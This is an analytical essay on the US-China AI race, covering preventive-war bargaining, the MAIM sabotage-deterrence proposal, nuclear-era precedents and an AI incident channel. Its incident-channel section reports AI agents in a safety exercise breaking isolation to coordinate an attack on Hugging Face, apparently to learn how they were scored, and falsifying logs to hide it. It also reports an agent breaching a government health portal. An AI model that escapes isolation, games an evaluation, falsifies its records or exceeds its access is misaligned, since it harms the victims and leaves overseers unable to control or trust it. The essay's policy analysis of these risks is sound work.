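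Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a prize worth 100. The declining state would win 60 of it on average by fighting now, but only 10 by fighting later. War would also cause each side losses worth 20. This example ignores anything the rising state could hand over today.

Fighting now is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state could get 90 − 20 = 70 from a later war, so it would concede at most 30 to avoid one. Since 30 is less than 40, the declining state attacks now. Both states would have done better if the rising state could have committed to handing over 50.

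The cost of war changes the answer:

| Cost of war to each side | Value of war now to the declining state | Most the rising state would concede later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 70 |

If nuclear retaliation raises each side's losses from war to 60, war now is worth nothing to the declining state, so it can do no worse by waiting and has no incentive to attack. If the losses are 40, it would need a concession of 20 to make waiting worthwhile, but the rising state would be strong enough to concede nothing. The declining state therefore has to guess how much its rival will concede.

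The declining state is certain to gain by attacking only if its expected winnings would otherwise fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. In the first row, they fall by 50 and the combined costs are 40. If AI shifted power by only a few points a year, the two states would have time to adjust their bargain. Preventive war over AI, like much of the case for racing, therefore depends on one side gaining a great deal of power very quickly.

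Concessions made today can help if the rising state can't take them back. If it handed over something worth 15 now and conceded 30 later, the declining state would have 45, which is better than war. But it is hard to think of a concession in AI that would stay valuable, because access to today's chips or models would be worth little against a superintelligence.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, applies the same reasoning to a possible American promise not to overthrow the Chinese government. He finds it hard to imagine anything Washington could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive strategic advantage, because international pressure would no longer work. He mentions the possibility of building the promise into the AI itself, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a replacement without that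 rule. Washington may not want to accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would have to trust that the rule was in place.

A dominant United States might also choose to leave China alone. Delaney points out that a confrontation could reduce American trade, divert resources from the country's own growth and, if some Chinese nuclear weapons had survived, put American cities at risk. But Chinese leaders would still depend on American goodwill or on the United States deciding that a confrontation would do it too much harm.

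RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines the related problem of promising restraint before anyone has AGI. In its model, two states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Until AGI arrives, they then repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying, even if it wants to. Inspections also become less effective as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. The recommended remedy is to create arrangements early that tie what each state gets after AGI to how it behaved before. That would address the right problem, but it would still depend on the state with AGI honouring those arrangements.

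### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed turning the temptation to attack into deterrence, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and a state seeking dominance would hold back because it expected the sabotage to succeed. They think that the United States and China are already in this situation and should make it more stable. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.)

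The threat applies to any state that tries to get a monopoly on power through AI, but it is not meant to affect ordinary AI services. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress were only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. A rival would want to stop this for fear that the other state would either dominate it or lose control of the AI.

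The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Missile strikes on data centres or power plants |
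| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues find these threats credible because frontier AI is easy to damage. A data centre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might not realise that sabotage had caused a model's disappointing results.

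*Superintelligence Strategy* sets several conditions for keeping MAIM stable. Each side has to know which actions would provoke which responses, and be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves customers. Neither should fortify its data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Companies should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and governments should keep AI chips from rogue states and terrorists. Inspections could eventually replace much of the spying, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site follows the rules. The arrangement is meant to be temporary and to buy time for something better.

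Under MAIM, a state would interrupt a rival's AI project before anyone had used it, rather than rely on retaliation as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop the nuclear programme of Iran, which had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

### Would the threat work?

A government that relies on sabotage has to know when its rival is close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres, the easiest things to watch, may reveal little about this. A better algorithm could matter as much. American officials and AI developers both said DeepSeek's R1 surprised them. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Spying could make matters worse,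 since an agent checking on a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Even good intelligence could often mislead a government into attacking the wrong target. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 out of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies correctly identify 90 percent of these but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. They would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, and miss five real bids. If a government attacked the flagged projects, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. It could reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but it would then miss more of the projects it feared.

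Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous. They argue that frightened states would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives them a reason to accept inspections. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. But MAIM requires each side to prepare the means of attack now, while the inspections that would make them safer to have don't yet exist.

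Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line. A company can hand research over to AI gradually, whereas a nuclear explosion is a single unmistakable event. Delaney expects that a leading country could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs in steps, each too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would make it useless as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if necessary.

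They add that vague threats can deter too. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a government might never be sure that a rival's AI had started working without people. AI already helps build its successors, which alarmed Amodei. This falls short of full recursion, but it shows how gradually a country could approach it.

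Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing AI. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, objects that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. Suppose a state must spend 10 on a project that would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. Going ahead still has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, while giving up is worth 0. To deter the state, the saboteur would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time or threaten further harm. If each successful act of sabotage also did 20 worth of damage elsewhere, the expected value of going ahead would fall to 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6, but threatening such harm brings both sides closer to war.

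Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might go ahead with its project anyway. They think MAIM would still help, because protecting the project would take money and time, and because a state that fortified its data centres and refused all talks would reveal its intentions. The first point is sound, but inferring a state's intentions this way is risky, since it might protect its data centres simply because a rival had threatened to attack them.

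The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war between nuclear powers. Rehman and colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They suggest that states could consider such a bid an act of war. International law would probably give their argument little support. As the political scientist Karl Mueller notes in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, a strike against an imminent attack may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not.

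Nuclear weapons make a large attack on American data centres extremely dangerous for China. They also make it less necessary because, if Fearon is right, a China with a secure deterrent would remain hard to conquer or coerce even if America had AGI. Chinese leaders would have most reason to attack if they believed American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, because they would have to act while those weapons could still deter retaliation. But nuclear weapons do less to prevent a covert hack, which takes far fewer resources than a war and is unlikely to provoke a nuclear response by itself.

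Delaney has put rough probabilities on the argument for MAIM. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as described. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's judgements, but anyone who supports MAIM needs to estimate the risk of that second outcome.

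RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic. Its simplest game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary, but in this model both sides carry it out. The result shows that two states able to sabotage each other won't necessarily hold back, though it partly follows from the choice of game and doesn't prove that real governments would behave this way.

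People who disagree about MAIM also disagree about how secure AI companies should be. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM would want American companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that China could see what they were doing and hack them if necessary. Someone who wants America to win the race would instead fortify the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Both would support research into inspections and alignment.

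### What would leaders have to believe?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, examines the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI, paying particular attention to what leaders expect AGI to do. It considers attacks to secure the benefits of AGI as well as attacks to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper as finding that the race does make war more likely, "if people believe in powerful AI". Advisers who persuade governments that AGI will transform the world may therefore also persuade them that it is worth a war.

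An exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) points in the same direction. Participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response is not necessarily an attack, and participants in an exercise do not face the consequences of their advice. But bypassing the usual procedures could remove a chance to question whether the first-mover advantage was real.

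RAND also developed a game called Breakwater to study when rivals in the AI race would turn to cyberattacks or military force. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so the game is not yet good evidence of what either government would do.

Chinese leaders may never want to attack American AI. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that they might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. This strategy would fit China's emphasis on adopting AI widely, and an attack would destroy the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts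 to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia has little hope of competing.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, but he thinks governments should plan for preventive attacks on AI. He groups the ways of averting such attacks into three, which correspond roughly to the numbers in the worked example. A government can reduce the 60 that the attacker hopes to win now, increase the 20 that the attacker would lose by going to war, or raise the 30 that the attacker could hope for later.

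Mueller calls the first approach "protect and preempt". A country can hide or harden its data centres, intercept attacks and keep enough spare capacity to recover. These measures don't rely on anyone believing a promise or a threat. But the country has to pay for them in advance, and they may slow its own AI development. An attacker can also look for whatever the defender left unprotected. If an attack is very cheap, as some cyberattacks are, a rival may try it even with little chance of success. The approach can also include destroying the rival's means of attack first, which could itself start a war.

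A country can also "threaten and respond". Mueller argues that it would probably have to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI industry. A state that was losing the race might willingly accept the destruction of both AI programmes, since its own would be the less valuable one. A nuclear threat could deter massive missile strikes on American infrastructure, but few people would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over a spoiled training run. Some attacks would also be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. That may be true for the state doing the sabotage, but the victim would find it harder to deter an attacker it couldn't identify.

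The third approach is to "reassure and reward". Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they were desperate about their strategic position. Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might be just as desperate. To make peace look better, the United States could share some technology, allow Chinese and American companies to work together, or open its AI development to outside observers. It could even deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable, as advocates of MAIM recommend. But it could later withdraw any of these benefits, so the commitment problem returns. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

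The approaches can conflict. A country can't protect its data centres as well as possible and also leave them open to attack to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may calm a rival, but it may also help the rival attack. Mueller looks for measures that avoid these conflicts, such as better ways to trace cyberattacks and enough spare capacity to recover from them, neither of which gives a country much new ability to attack others.

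He and David Frelinger later developed some of these ideas into a broader strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. A more resilient AI industry would give rivals less reason to attack it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. These proposals seem safer than MAIM as long as no government is about to gain a decisive advantage. If one were, resilience would protect the leader's programme without reassuring the country that was losing.

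### What governments did about nuclear weapons

In three cases from the early nuclear age, governments faced a similar decision about whether to attack first. The possible attacker in each case was the stronger state, however, while MAIM is mostly about a weaker state attacking the leader.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, a philosopher better known as a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government did not attack. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. American intelligence also thought there was more time, and weeks before the test it still considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. In April 1950 a National Security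 Council paper, NSC 68, rejected preventive war on the grounds that atomic attacks alone would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender and that many Americans would find such a war repugnant.

This suggests that a government can let a great advantage disappear without going to war. But the Soviet bomb threatened to make the two countries more equal, while a rival's superintelligence might make them less equal. In the worked example, the declining state's expected winnings would fall much further. On the other hand, an American attack on the Soviet Union in 1948 would not have brought nuclear retaliation, whereas an attack on China or the United States today might.

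The United States came closer to a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the following year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone, and Johnson accepted their advice. China tested its first bomb a month later.

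The Americans also wrongly expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plutonium facilities would not have stopped the test. Critics of MAIM could fairly cite this as a warning, since a better algorithm is much harder to identify than a nuclear reactor. The case is weaker evidence that Washington would show the same restraint over AI. Johnson's advisers knew that a first Chinese bomb did not threaten American dominance, and they might have decided differently if they had thought China was about to become the most powerful country in the world.

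In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China, which already had a few nuclear weapons but poor means of delivering them. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities, and Beijing heard similar hints from other sources. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart in September, and border talks began in October.

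The threats probably helped bring China to the talks, but they did not stop its nuclear programme. China carried out two more tests that September, including one of a hydrogen bomb. In October, the Chinese leadership was frightened enough to leave Beijing and put its forces on high alert, even though the talks were about to begin. Moscow's main demands concerned the border, so Chinese leaders could reduce the danger by negotiating without giving up their weapons. A country threatened under MAIM would have to give up its AI project.

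## Has fear of escalation also restrained the two governments?

Fear of war has given the two governments a reason to talk. They have agreed that humans should control certain military decisions and that each side should warn the other about serious AI incidents. Their restraint is limited to how they would use AI and behave in a crisis, and neither has promised to build less powerful AI or to build it more slowly.

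### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The officials apparently did not discuss nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

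When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington that September. The results of the two summits included tariff cuts, a longer trade truce and better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

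In written commitments at the September summit, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese write AI. The Trump administration now uses that term for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the usual sense.

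The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said it would be in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as 27 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the exchange had taken place or produced anything. Officials may have postponed it or met without publicity.

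Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this was apparently not the promised exchange. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. According to the official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

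The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and accepted no limits on their arsenals. AI was not among the declaration's other subjects, which were the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts, according to Croucher (2026) in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

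The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. He mentioned a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons too, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

### Human control of what?

The 2024 commitment covers only the decision whether to use nuclear weapons. Either country can still let AI interpret satellite warnings, sort intelligence or draft a president's options. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States had made a broader commitment on its own that also covered actions that inform the decision. The 2024 commitment required little of either government, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. But an official in either country can now cite it against a colleague who proposes automating retaliation.

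The Shenzhen understanding is broader but much less certain. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but Xinhua's report of the remark does not mention military decisions.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to take part each time an automated defence shot down a drone, while the second would allow a general to approve an operation and leave every later choice to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to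 keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The second version would fit more easily with American plans. Hegseth announced in September that the United States would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

A reported American mistake shows that having a human involved may guarantee little. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN story from the conflict between the United States and Iran. In the spring of 2026, intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces gathered to board the ship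 before a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and got the operation cancelled.

The Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the incident, so the account depends on CNN's four sources. If the account is accurate, a human prevented the mistake, but humans had also accepted the report, sent the aircraft and assembled the troops. If the senior analyst had been busy that day and the boarding had gone ahead, it would still have satisfied a rule that a human must be involved.

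Huxiu suggests that the story led to the September agreement, because CNN published it on 18 September and Chinese and American negotiators met two days later. The timing is weak evidence, since officials plan state visits well in advance, and neither government has linked the story to the agreement.

### How would an incident channel work?

The incident channel is more practical than the promises about human control, but the two governments have yet to settle most of its details. Neither has publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

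Two incidents in 2026 show what it might be for. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise, the incident that alarmed Amodei. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to find out how the exercise was scored. VOA reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

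No government ordered either break-in. But if the victim had been a Chinese hospital or weapons laboratory, Chinese investigators would have found intruders from an American company covering their tracks, and might well have suspected an American intelligence agency.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a notice would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's higher threshold is probably more realistic, because officials would soon stop paying attention if every incident led to a notice. Huxiu cites a British think tank's count of 306 incidents in July 2026 in which AI escaped control, or about ten a day.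 Sending notices for only one in a hundred would mean about three a month.

The first report would have to come from a company, because companies run the agents. Triolo says each government would therefore need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Technical staff, perhaps at an existing AI safety institute, would then decide whether an incident was serious enough to report to the other country. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, the news should quickly reach both presidents.

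A useful notice would at least identify the systems the agent entered, when it got in, and whether the developer has stopped it. It would also need enough technical detail for the victim to find and remove the agent, but those details could reveal an unknown software flaw that either country's hackers might use. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of high tension, but only if both sides protect sensitive information.

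Timing may be a bigger problem. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. For nine days after the attack began, an American official on an incident line would have had nothing to report. Such a line therefore also needs a way for the victim to ask whether an intruder belongs to the other side, and someone needs the authority to make companies investigate quickly.

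Even a prompt notice might be a lie, since a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese investigators find an American AI agent in an electricity company's network and think there is a 60 percent chance that Washington sent it. They expect Washington to report a real accident 80 percent of the time. If Washington reports an accident, the chance they should assign to a deliberate attack depends on how often they think Washington would pass off an attack as an accident, as the table shows.

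| How often Washington would lie about an attack | After a notice | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 43% | 82% |
| 10% of the time | 16% | 87% |

A notice calms Beijing much more if Washington has a reputation for honesty, which it could earn by reporting embarrassing accidents that China would not have discovered. But having a channel also makes silence more alarming, because Beijing expects to hear about accidents. If Washington is silent only because the company has not yet noticed the accident, the channel could make a crisis worse.

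Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is much better suited to the first kind, since a government has no reason to announce its own attack. The cargo ship incident doesn't fit neatly into either category. The AI harmed nobody and entered no foreign system, but it nearly caused a confrontation at sea, and the Americans would have been reluctant to tell China how they were using it.

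### Cold War precedents

An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union developed several, including a direct line between Washington and Moscow. They set it up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had sometimes taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The promise also covered unidentified objects on missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. It is a good model for an AI channel because it requires the side that detects interference, as well as the side that caused it, to notify the other. Under a similar agreement, a Chinese or American officer who found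 an AI agent in an early-warning network would have a reason to call the other side before assuming it was an attack.

The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea dealt with more routine dangers. It forbade ships to simulate attacks on each other, and officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. Regular meetings would suit AI too, since the kinds of incident that matter will keep changing.

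AI accidents are harder for governments to report than accidents involving nuclear weapons or warships. Governments owned the weapons and ships, so they usually knew about an accident before anyone else did. They also had few nuclear accidents to report, and a detonation was clearly serious enough to count.

These measures did not end the arms race. The Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly tripled between 1971 and 1986. Washington and Beijing can likewise discuss AI accidents while racing to develop AI, so the talks are poor evidence that either is about to slow down.

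Bigger agreements sometimes followed. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first jointly declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits their declaration with helping to create the conditions for treaties in 1987 and 1991. The 1987 treaty eliminated a whole category of missiles. But Gorbachev was also trying to end an expensive confrontation, and that probably contributed more to the treaties than the declaration did. Mint also reports that more ambitious talks in 1986 broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defence. Golden Dome, the current US missile defence plan, could obstruct talks with China in the same way.

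The American and Chinese armed forces already have some measures to limit the risk of escalation. Defence officials met in Washington in early November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though disagreements inside the US administration have slowed it.

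A line of communication between the two governments helps only if both use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Soviet and American leaders grew used to using their channels over many years, but China's government has often withdrawn military contact when it is angry.

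### Why have they not gone further?

None of the commitments on AI includes verification. A promise of human control would be especially hard to check, because an inspector could watch an officer approve a launch in an exercise and still not know whether the software would require that approval in a war.

Many in Beijing also suspect, with some reason, that American proposals are meant to hold China back. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Korea Times reports that in December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. A Chinese official could believe the denial and still conclude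 that Washington wants China to remain the weaker side.

This suspicion affects even the incident channel. According to Huxiu, the two sides have not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry says it is willing to keep talking to the United States but stresses the central role of the United Nations. China has more support at the UN than it would have if the two countries wrote the rules together or American companies proposed them.

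Several Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes before everything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, did not want people with interests at stake to decide the pace of progress. But he supported safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Triolo says each country would need something very similar at home. Beijing may therefore accept an incident channel, because it would not require China to slow down.

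Washington has also agreed to safeguards with China while insisting that the United States stay ahead in AI. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A day later he announced "joint guardrails" with China, while repeating that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports. Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition and that the United States must stay ahead.

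Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so the United States does not want to give up its lead and China does not want to make that lead permanent.

It is also uncertain how much of the progress came from fear of escalation. Bessent's wish to prevent a misunderstanding suggests that fear played a part. But officials prepared the AI exchange within the trade talks, according to UDN, and both presidents wanted successful summits during a fragile trade truce. Governments can also announce an AI dialogue without conceding much. The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons is better evidence of fear, because neither side could expect to make money from it.

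### A cartel for military AI

Even two governments that wanted to limit military AI might not manage it, because an agreement has to provide enough information to expose cheating without revealing so much that it weakens the country under inspection. In their 2023 article "Dual Use Deception", Vaynman and Volpe argue that how hard this is depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

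Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor because satellites can see them, they have almost no civilian use, and counting them reveals few other secrets. With AI, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could expose other secrets, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put it in their "dead zone". A data centre may hold a bank's records, a company's best model and an army's targeting system, so the closer inspectors look, the more reason the host has to keep them out.

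The proposed cartel would change the technology rather than send in more inspectors. If military models could run only on specially marked chips, inspectors could count those chips and largely ignore everything else. A small group might manage this because the most advanced AI depends on relatively few companies, which could refuse to supply anyone who broke the rules.

But the marked chips would reassure a rival only if ordinary chips were not used for military work. To check that, inspectors would have to enter the ordinary data centres, which the cartel was meant to avoid. The chips themselves could perhaps be designed to block military tasks, but image-recognition software looks much the same whether it is used to find delivery trucks or missile launchers.

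A strict separation would also deny both countries' armed forces the quick access to new commercial models that they badly want. Each side would have to wait for special versions of models that its opponent might already be using in secret.

A cartel also has to control supply. Its members would have to stop publishing the weights of their most capable models, but Chinese companies use openness to win users from American competitors. As AI became cheaper to build, the cartel would have to admit newcomers, or they would sell what its members had agreed to withhold.

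The members would then have to agree on what each of them may have. China would object to a rule that preserved the American lead, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan, and the United States would object to one that let China catch up.

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and other exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls the sale of equipment that could help a country build a bomb. The superpowers could cooperate because both already had plenty of nuclear weapons and wanted fewer countries to get them. They could also list the most sensitive equipment, such as uranium enrichment plants, which few civilian buyers needed. But a similar list for AI would begin with chips that nearly every technology company wants to buy.
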